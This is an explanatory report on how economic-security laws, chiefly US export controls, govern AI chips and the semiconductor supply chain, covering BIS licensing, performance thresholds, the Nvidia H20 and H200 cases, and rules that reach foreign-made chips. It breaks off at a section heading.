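# Economic-security laws as tools for governing AI chips and semiconductor supply chains

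## Economic-security laws and the AI chip supply chain

An economic-security law lets a government restrict, direct or support commerce to protect national security or essential supply. In the 2020s governments have applied such laws heavily to semiconductors, especially AI chips, the processors used in data centres to train and run AI models. In October 2022 the United States issued export controls intended to keep China from buying the most advanced chips or the machines to make them. Other governments have since tightened controls of their own, intervened in chip companies and paid for new factories at home.

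Economic-security laws cover five powers. A government can refuse an export, usually by requiring a licence and then withholding it. It can tax or cap imports. It can subsidise production, with conditions attached. It can screen ownership, blocking a foreign buyer or forcing one to sell. And it can give orders directly to a company, as the Dutch government did in 2025 with the chipmaker Nexperia. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) covers only subsidies, export controls and investment screening, but tariffs and direct orders have become too important in the chip trade to leave out.

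Distinguishing between these powers is useful because they fail for different reasons. Blocking an export achieves little if the buyer can find a substitute in another country. A government can subsidize chip factories without foreign cooperation, but they take years to build. Ownership screening covers only companies within the government's jurisdiction, and tariffs affect only goods that someone wants to import.

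| Jurisdiction | Statute | Power |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | License or refuse exports of dual-use items (goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses) |
| United States | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Regulate or block foreign transactions in a declared emergency |
| United States | Trade Expansion Act, Section 232 (1962) | Restrict imports on national-security grounds |
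| United States | Defense Production Act (1950) | Screen foreign acquisitions; give priority to defence orders |
| United States | CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | Subsidise chip production, with conditions |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (1949) | License exports; screen foreign investment |
| Japan | Economic Security Promotion Act (2022) | Support critical supplies; vet equipment in essential infrastructure |
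| Netherlands | Goods Availability Act (1952) | Give companies orders about essential goods |
| European Union | Dual-Use Regulation (2021) | License exports; let member states add controls |
| European Union | Chips Act (2023) | Support chip production; impose priority orders in a crisis |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act (1986) | License exports of strategic items |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act (1993) | License exports of strategic high-tech goods |
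| United Kingdom | National Security and Investment Act (2021) | Screen, block or unwind acquisitions |
| China | Export Control Law (2020) | License or ban exports of controlled items |
| China | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Take countermeasures against foreign parties |

### Where the idea came from

Several of these statutes, and the reasoning behind them, are decades older than the current talk of economic security. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the reasoning to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade toward smaller partners and then exploit their dependence on it. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the argument for global networks. They used the term "chokepoint effect" for the ability of a state with jurisdiction over a hub that everyone uses to shut out its adversaries.

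Japan made this an explicit government programme early, in November 2021, when a new ministerial council on economic security set three aims. The trade ministry (METI) lists them in *Japan's economic security strategies and challenges for businesses* as greater self-reliance, an "advantage and indispensability" in technology, and an international order that rests on basic values and the rule of law. Indispensability, which means making other countries need Japan, is more unusual than self-reliance because it treats a strong export industry as a security asset. The ministry cites the pandemic, Russia's aggression against Ukraine and US-China technological rivalry as reasons for the wider turn to economic security. The council first met three months before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, so the war can explain later urgency but not why the programme began.

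The Trump administration's February 2025 investment policy, cited in the law firm Paul Weiss's review of that year, holds that "economic security is national security". As a result, officials screening foreign investments began to weigh a company's importance to the US economy as well as its defence contracts or military technology. By that standard, it is hard to name a large chip company outside the law's reach.

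### One chip, from design to data centre

The H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, is a useful example because in 2026 the US and Chinese governments were both deciding whether Chinese companies could obtain it. Nvidia designs the chip in California but, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), relies on suppliers, most of them in Asia, for every phase of manufacturing. The US government has the most direct control at the design stage. It can require a licence for the finished chip, the design files or the software engineers use to design the circuits. According to Akimitsu's figures, one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, and three firms hold 74% of the market for design software.

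Chip factories need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, using light of very short wavelength. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker, so the Dutch government can block their export. In practice the US government can too, because ASML's subsystems come partly from California and Connecticut, as Bradford and colleagues note. Other steps depend on American suppliers such as Applied Materials and on Japanese suppliers, whose strengths include cleaning and etching equipment, according to METI. Refusing to export equipment works slowly. It can stop new factories, but it has little effect at first on machines already installed and none on chips already made.

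Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the H200's logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, in Taiwan about sixteen weeks before the chip ships. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does roughly 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Taiwan's government could stop a sale by denying an export licence. The US government could also stop it under the foreign direct product rule, which controls goods that foreign factories make with specified American technology or equipment. A former US export-control official quoted by Bradford and colleagues said that one American tool among a hundred foreign ones is enough to bring a wafer under US law.

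The logic die needs fast memory beside it to do AI work. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built as stacks of memory dies. Only three companies sell HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The South Korean government controls exports by the first two, but US rules also apply to them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Samsung shipped about seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before a new round of US controls effectively closed that market.

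TSMC then joins logic and memory using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). This process places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. This happens about eight weeks before shipment, and TSMC does around 90% of such work, so the same two governments have a second chance to intervene.

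Control over the chips weakens after packaging. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's products. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the hardware network at this stage as much harder to trace, with many components and with sites near the data centres, for example in Mexico. The governments that can intervene are those of the countries where the factories are located and those whose borders the servers cross. Governments can also redirect a chip without stopping it. When the US government licensed small numbers of H200s for China in February 2026, it required that they first be inspected in the United States. A chip going from Taiwan to China would therefore have to cross the Pacific twice and incur a 25% US import tariff.

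At the last step, the buyer's own government can intervene. Nvidia says in its *2026 Annual Report* that the Chinese government has discouraged customers from buying or using its data-centre products. Powers with no security purpose can also affect whether chips are used, because the chips need a grid connection to run. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that Ireland's energy regulator requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand.

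### Why concentration gives governments a hold

Akimitsu measures concentration at each step of the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same result. Cloud computing scores 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal firms, and HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to about two and a half. CoWoS packaging scores 8,100, the square of TSMC's 90% share, and EUV lithography scores 10,000. Competition law can do little about these highly concentrated steps, since a merger review in one country cannot create a second ASML in another. Akimitsu argues that this is why governments resort to export controls and industrial policy.

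Akimitsu adds that the danger at a chokepoint is losing the input altogether, since a higher price for one small component barely changes the cost of the final product. That is true for most of the chain, but HBM is a partial exception. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips, so its price matters as well as its availability.

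A government cannot tell from a high score which step to control. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of all CoWoS packaging and of all HBM (measured by value). Their share of the world's advanced logic output was only about 12%. The rest of the logic went into phones, personal computers and other products. These estimates come from a simulation that infers chip volumes from company revenues and assumed prices, so the exact shares could be off, but the error is unlikely to be large enough to close the gap. A restriction on HBM or advanced packaging would therefore fall almost entirely on AI chips, while a restriction on advanced logic would also affect many phones.

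Having few suppliers also means there are few places to watch, which makes it feasible to monitor chip production, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and recommends that governments deliberately keep the supply chain concentrated, partly by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment.

This advice conflicts with self-reliance, the other half of economic security. The concentration that lets the US government cut off a Chinese buyer also leaves the United States exposed to an earthquake, a blockade or a war around Taiwan. The historian Chris Miller, whom Bradford and colleagues cite, compares the loss of TSMC alone to the Great Depression. Self-reliance requires more factories in more countries, and every new factory is one more place to monitor. But the conflict is smaller than it looks.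 *The Closing Window* recommends, at a minimum, that chipmaking equipment go only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime, and a TSMC plant in Arizona or Japan would presumably pass that test. Such a plant spreads the physical risk without giving control to a government that doesn't already share it.

China also has chokepoints. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which it put under export licensing in 2023 and banned from export to the United States in 2024. The H200 is a silicon chip, and gallium matters more for the power electronics and optical links that data centres also need. Akimitsu finds that the concentration comes from refining capacity rather than geology, since gallium occurs wherever there is bauxite. Other countries could in principle rebuild that capacity, though not quickly.

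### From statute to licence

These statutes set out purposes and broad powers, but none names the H200. An agency or cabinet turns the powers into rules with lists and thresholds, and an official then applies the rules to one company. For the H200, the statute is the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces dual-use export rules, changed its policy on the chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and the February licence followed. Japan's 2022 Act works through similar steps. A cabinet policy sets criteria for critical products, a cabinet order designated eleven of them, including semiconductors, and a minister approves a single company's plan.

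The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts four comprehensive statutes on dual-use exports since 1949, through which Congress has passed much of that power to the executive. The usual justification is that export decisions are too detailed and too urgent for legislation. Nvidia's H20 chip supports this argument. Nvidia designed it to fall just below the American performance thresholds, and in April 2025 the government brought it under control by informing the company that it now needed a licence to export the chip. Congress could hardly have amended a statute that quickly for each new product.

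But the same discretion let the administration reverse itself on the H20 within months and announce in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, both without a vote in Congress. Bradford and colleagues judge the main constraints on US export-control policy to be political rather than legal. Officials can also add terms at the last step that are not in any published rule. After licensing some H20 sales in August 2025, for example, US officials said they expected 15% or more of the revenue.

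Congress can also write executive rules into statute. US restrictions on investment in Chinese chip and AI companies took effect in January 2025 as regulations under the president's emergency powers. Paul Weiss reports that Congress put an expanded version into statute at the end of that year and told the Treasury to fill in the details by regulation.

A statute's text is therefore a poor guide to what happens to chips in practice. Assessing each power means establishing what the law permits, how governments use it, and whether that use is effective for AI hardware, since buyers may find another supplier, ship chips by another route, or rent computing power abroad.

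## How an AI chip export licence works

A US company that wants to send an AI chip abroad must first establish how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to and who will use it. If export controls cover the sale, the company must apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS can refuse. The H200 has needed a licence for China since Nvidia launched it. The January 2026 rule kept that requirement and changed only the standard for judging applications.

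### The statute, the regulations and the control list

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the president control direct exports of dual-use items, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) that the aim is to restrict exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential.

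The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations. It can amend them without first consulting the public because ECRA exempts them from the usual notice-and-comment procedure. For example, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales, took effect on 15 January, the day it was published.

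The regulations include the Commerce Control List, which gives every controlled item a code. AI chips are under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Servers that contain these chips are under 4A090. A listed item does not need a licence for every country. Each entry gives a reason for control (for AI chips, mainly "regional stability"), and the exporter checks that reason against the destination to see whether a licence is needed.

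### Measuring a chip

Entry 3A090 uses two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network takes this form. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Published specifications already include this doubling, so their figure for trillions of operations per second only has to be multiplied by the number of bits.

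The formula includes bit length because chips run faster on less precise numbers. An H100, the H200's predecessor, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of about 15,800, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting one format over another. If the formats give different results, the rule uses the highest. Datasheets often advertise a doubled rate for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the rule uses the ordinary dense rate.

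The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only logic made with non-planar transistors counts towards that area, which in practice means processes of about 16 nanometres or finer. The October 2023 version of 3A090 combines the two measures in four tests, and a chip that meets any of them is controlled.

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
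|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Below a TPP of 4,800, the tests apply only to chips that the maker designs or markets for data centres, which leaves out most gaming cards.

The density tests close a loophole. With a TPP limit alone, a company could sell small, efficient chips that each fell under 4,800, and the buyer could connect many of them into a cluster. To pass the density tests as well, the designer has to use a lot of silicon for little performance, which makes the cluster expensive.

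Four Nvidia chips show how this works. The inputs are specifications for dense arithmetic, except the B200's logic area, which is an estimate. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has two dies, each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
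|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8.0 |

The H100 and H200 have more than three times the TPP that triggers control, and the B200 has seven and a half times as much. The H20 meets none of the four tests, though it comes close on two. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. The tests that start at a TPP of 1,600 also require a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. Nvidia stayed under both limits by using the same large die as in the H100 and disabling most of its computing capacity, which leaves the H20 with 15% of the H100's TPP. This design would make no sense for any purpose other than passing the rule.

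### What a limit on computing power leaves out

Nvidia did not cut the H20's memory. The chip reads data from memory faster than an H100 does, and for some AI work that speed matters more than how fast the chip does arithmetic.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, which limits it to about 48 tokens per second for a single user. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 57. The H20 is therefore roughly a fifth faster than the H100 on this task, although the H100 needed a licence and the H20 did not.

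That is the H20's best case. A commercial service handles many users at once, so each pass through memory yields many tokens and arithmetic becomes the limit again. Arithmetic also limits training, where the H100 can be up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20, the ratio of their TPPs. A limit on TPP therefore restrains training much more than running a finished model. This gap has become more of a problem as developers have come to rely on models that generate long chains of reasoning.

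The limits on each chip did not restrict how many chips could be exported, and they did not cover memory bandwidth. In January 2026, BIS added a cap on volume and a ceiling on memory bandwidth.

### Destinations and buyers

China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The chip controls treat Macau the same way, and since 2020 US export rules have counted Hong Kong as part of China. Exporters must also check who owns the buyer, because a data centre in Malaysia counts as a Chinese buyer if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China.

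Rules of this kind can easily leave gaps. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acknowledged one in May 2026: its suspension of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for controlling chip exports worldwide, had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year.

Separate tests apply to the end user and the end use, whatever the chip's TPP. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to foreign parties on the Entity List. Other provisions cover military and military-intelligence users, and work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.

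The Pentagon keeps its own list of alleged Chinese military companies, but being on it does not make a company a "military end user" under the BIS regulations. BIS could therefore approve chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's 2026 list. Timing explains some of the overlap. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. The rest of the overlap exists because the Pentagon and BIS use different definitions.

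### The application and the decision

The exporter applies through an online BIS system, describing the item, the quantity, the buyer, the end user and the intended use. BIS then refers most applications to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, a committee chaired by the Commerce Department considers the case and its chair decides. A department that objects can appeal to a board of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, but officials can pause this period, for example while they wait for information from the applicant.

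The regulations also set the standard for reviewing each application. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to overcome a default refusal. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review there is no default, but officials may still refuse the licence or approve it with conditions. Neither standard requires them to publish their reasons.

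Presidential support does not guarantee a quick licensing decision. In early February 2026, two months after President Trump announced Nvidia's H200 sales to China, the sales were still on hold pending a national-security review. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, attributes the delay to the State Department. Chinese customers had stopped ordering until they knew whether the US would grant licences and on what terms.

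### Is-informed letters

Several provisions of the regulations let BIS inform a company that a particular item, buyer or use requires a licence, which is quicker than amending the control list. The requirement binds the company as soon as it is informed. Exporters call the notice an is-informed letter. BIS can first give the notice by telephone, provided it confirms it in writing within two working days.

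US controls on AI chips began with a letter in August 2022, in which the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the A100 and H100 to China or Russia. BIS published its first general rule about six weeks later. In October 2023 a second letter applied new limits to Nvidia several weeks before they officially took effect. A third, in April 2025, covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The TPP formula ignores both kinds of bandwidth. BIS also used letters in May 2025 to restrict sales of chip-design software to China, and withdrew them about six weeks later.

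The letters save less time than they would in another field of regulation, because ECRA already lets BIS issue binding rules without public comment. But BIS still has to draft a rule, clear it with other departments and publish it, and the rule applies to everyone, whereas a letter can deal with one product overnight.

The drawback is that a letter binds only the company that receives it. A competitor with a similar chip can keep exporting until BIS writes to it too. The public usually learns of a letter from the recipient's filings to investors. After its letter on the H20, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments on the chip, which it had designed to comply with the published rule. Companies can therefore hardly rely on a chip staying exportable because it complies with the published thresholds.

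### From the first rule to the H20's return

The October 2022 rule created entry 3A090 and set its threshold at 4,800, just below the A100's score of 4,992. The rule covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power of the A100 and H100 for AI work but lowered the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies bought them in large numbers for about a year.

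In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed condition and added performance density, which brought Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips under control. Nvidia then designed the H20. Each time BIS controlled one feature, Nvidia reduced that feature and kept the others.

The H20 ban lasted three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, and the following month officials attached the demand for a share of revenue. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia made no H20 sales to China in the quarter ending that July and that, according to its finance chief Colette Kress, the government had published no regulation implementing the revenue share. Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the politics allowed. Sales were about $50 million, according to a summary of the company's earnings call by the software firm VectorShift.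 The stated reasons were geopolitics and growing Chinese competition.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced sales of the H200 in return for a 25% payment. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

### The January 2026 rule

The rule that followed gives case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,824 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, is at about 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS probably chose the TPP limit with that chip in mind. The B200 exceeds both limits. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, which the 2022 test covered, but the exporter must report it.

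Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports from a third country still face a presumption of denial, which is why H200s from Taiwan are routed through the United States. Sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere face the same presumption. The law firm Pillsbury points out that corporate structure alone can disqualify an application. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, even though US officials would presumably find the Singapore site easier to inspect.

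To qualify, the exporter must supply a list of certifications. Some concern the chips and the American market:

- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test every shipment there before export. It may test a sample from each batch, and it checks that computing power, memory and connections do not exceed the figures in the application.
- Exports must not delay any American customer's order, or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. John Molenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department the day before the rule took effect that a global memory shortage could make this hard to satisfy, Pillsbury reports.
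- Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

BIS's introduction to the rule expresses the 50% cap in terms of shipments, while the binding text compares total TPP. For a single model, both give the same limit because every unit has the same TPP. More importantly, the count starts at the product's launch. An exporter that has sold a million H200s to American customers over several years may therefore send half a million to China, even if American demand has since shifted to newer chips.

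Other certifications concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's physical security, and obtain an account of how the buyer screens its own customers. Screening matters because a cloud company can rent its chips to remote users anywhere. The exporter therefore also has to list any intended remote users who are in, or have owners in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

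A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to pass on the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of any model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as Alibaba has often done with its Qwen models. BIS would probably struggle to prove which chips had trained a given model.

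### Approvals and deliveries

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but ECRA allows congressional committees to obtain the records and release them. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records on 19 November 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026 and gives totals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD.

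BIS therefore approved about a quarter of what companies requested. It did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some applications may have been pending or withdrawn. The 50% cap would also have been an obstacle, because to export 3.4 million chips under it, the makers would need to have shipped 6.8 million of the same products to American customers.

An approval is permission to ship, and for most of 2026 very little moved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries carry the words "Approved, not shipped". Officials and the press described the same gap at the time:

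| Date (2026) | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Late February | A Commerce Department enforcement official told Congress that, to his knowledge, no H200s had gone to China |
| May | About ten Chinese firms had clearance, with up to 75,000 chips per licence, and none had received any |
| July | Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China or Hong Kong |
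| August | The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent |
| August to October | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China |
| November | Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping them |

The February statement comes from Firstpost, and the May figures come from The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports Kessler's testimony. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports the August deliveries and puts each buyer's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips. That figure is hard to reconcile with licences of 75,000 chips, but a company can hold more than one licence, and Tencent's total of 150,000 would match two.

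Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, on both the sales figure and the halt. She did not say why shipments had stopped or whether they would resume. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government's restrictions on imports.

The number of chips that arrived is uncertain. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, revenue of $2.4 billion would represent 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of the number approved. That roughly fits Reuters' report that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but not its report that some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Chinese approval. If the revenue covered all the stored chips, each would have sold for at most $4,000, far below any plausible price. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sales, or the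 600,000 figure may be too high. The revenue is stronger evidence because Nvidia has to account for it to investors.

### Why sell, and can BIS check the buyers?

The administration has given several reasons for the sales. Trump cited jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, in remarks that the law firm ArentFox Schiff quotes in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Firstpost, the administration, led on this subject by the White House adviser David Sacks, also argues that if Chinese companies can buy good American chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will have less reason to catch up.

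For that to work, Chinese buyers have to keep choosing American chips over local ones. FDD argues that they won't, because Beijing is admitting the chips only as a reversible measure to relieve a shortage while Chinese manufacturers expand. Events in 2026 support this view, as the Chinese government protected its domestic chipmakers' market by holding back chips that Chinese companies had ordered, even though the United States had permitted the sales. At a January hearing covered in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), Mast made the broader objection that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. The rule does not permit free sale, so the strength of his objection depends on how well the rule's conditions work.

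Egan and Sanders at the Center for a New American Security, and McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that the US government cannot verify what the buyers certify. An exporter can find out whether a customer has a screening policy, but it has no good way of knowing whether the customer follows it, or whether a small company renting computing power in Shenzhen is acting for a military laboratory. US officials can inspect sites in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation.

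In the rule, BIS undertakes to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. Exporters who knowingly lie to BIS also risk prison. But for the buyer's screening, the exporter only has to obtain a description and pass it on, and a company that unknowingly forwards a false description has not lied. BIS's paperwork estimate does not suggest deep investigation either. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and added 28.3 hours of work in total, or about seventeen minutes per application.

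The objection applies most to the conditions on military use, remote users and model weights, which are the ones meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese armed forces. Checking those conditions depends on trusting people in China. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance without that trust, and BIS can check the 50% cap against the exporter's sales records.

Intermediaries add to the difficulty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says the released records include requests by Nvidia to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales. The committee calls these firms only possible fronts, and a request does not mean that BIS approved their use. But if even some of them were fronts, Nvidia's checks had failed before any chip left the country, while BIS could still refuse the licence.

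## Extending controls to foreign-made chips and equipment

Most AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, are made outside the United States. If US export rules applied only to goods shipped from the United States, a Chinese buyer could order from Taiwan or the Netherlands instead. The Export Administration Regulations therefore also cover some foreign-made goods. The de minimis rule covers goods that contain enough American parts, and the foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with certain American technology.

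### Counting American parts

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product comes under US jurisdiction when controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. The share is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few, such as Iran and North Korea. A part counts as controlled content only if its American supplier would need a licence to send it to the same destination on its own.

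Suppose a German company sells a wafer-inspection machine to a Chinese factory for $10 million. The machine contains a $3 million American laser system that would need a licence for export to China, and $1 million of ordinary American cables and fasteners that would not. The controlled share is 30%, so the German company needs a US licence. If it replaces $600,000 of the laser system with German parts, the share falls to 24% and the de minimis rule no longer applies. For some goods BIS has set the threshold at zero, so a single controlled part is enough to trigger the licence requirement.

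### Following the technology

An AI chip from Taiwan may contain no American parts at all. The foreign direct product rule can still cover it, because that rule depends on how the factory made the chip. Take an AI chip that a Singaporean company designs, TSMC makes in Taiwan and a data centre in Shanghai wants to buy. The exporter has to answer four questions:

1. **Is it a controlled kind of chip?** Suppose it has a TPP of 8,000. That is above 4,800, so it falls under entry 3A090.
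2. **Did American technology help to make it?** American design software of a listed type is enough. So is a factory in which a major piece of equipment is itself a product of such technology, even if the equipment maker built it in Malaysia. TSMC's advanced factories all have equipment of this kind.
3. **Does the rule cover the destination?** For AI chips it now covers every country.
4. **Does this sale need a licence?** So far the chip has only come under US jurisdiction. The exporter next checks the destination and buyer, as it would for a chip made in Texas. A sale to Shanghai needs a licence, and BIS would presume denial because the chip is not coming from the United States.

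A contract manufacturer often can't tell who is behind a design, so US rules require it to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, unless the designer has approved status or other evidence rebuts the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS narrowed the ways to rebut this presumption in November 2026, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

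US officials have no police powers in Taiwan or the Netherlands, but they can punish a foreign company by cutting it off from the American suppliers it depends on. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says equipment makers that defy the rule could lose access to American technology, be fined or even have their assets seized. TSMC could survive losing almost any one customer more easily than losing American machines and the engineers who maintain them.

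### The Entity List and its subsidiaries

Huawei's case shows why the US government needed both the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule. BIS put Huawei on the list in May 2019, so exporters needed a licence to send it anything under US jurisdiction. TSMC kept making Huawei's phone chips because they were outside US jurisdiction at the time. In May 2020 BIS wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking its orders. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29% in 2021, although part of the fall came from the sale of its Honor phone brand.

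A listing traditionally covered only the company that BIS named. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying, although exporters were supposed to be cautious because of the connection. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company that listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Stakes held by different listed parties are added together, so a factory is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%. Exporters therefore had to investigate who owned their customers as well as check whether the customers themselves were listed.

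This affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own rule on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The affiliates rule will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again.

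The notice gives no reason for the extension. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) attributes it to the truce, and China's actions fit that explanation. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026) announced a matching extension from 10 November. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports a similar step on a separate Chinese blacklist and attributes it to September trade talks in the United States. Both governments were bargaining over security restrictions as part of trade negotiations.

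The suspension matters less for AI chips, whose rules have their own test for Chinese parent companies, than for equipment, spare parts and less powerful chips, which a listed company's subsidiary may be able to buy without a licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

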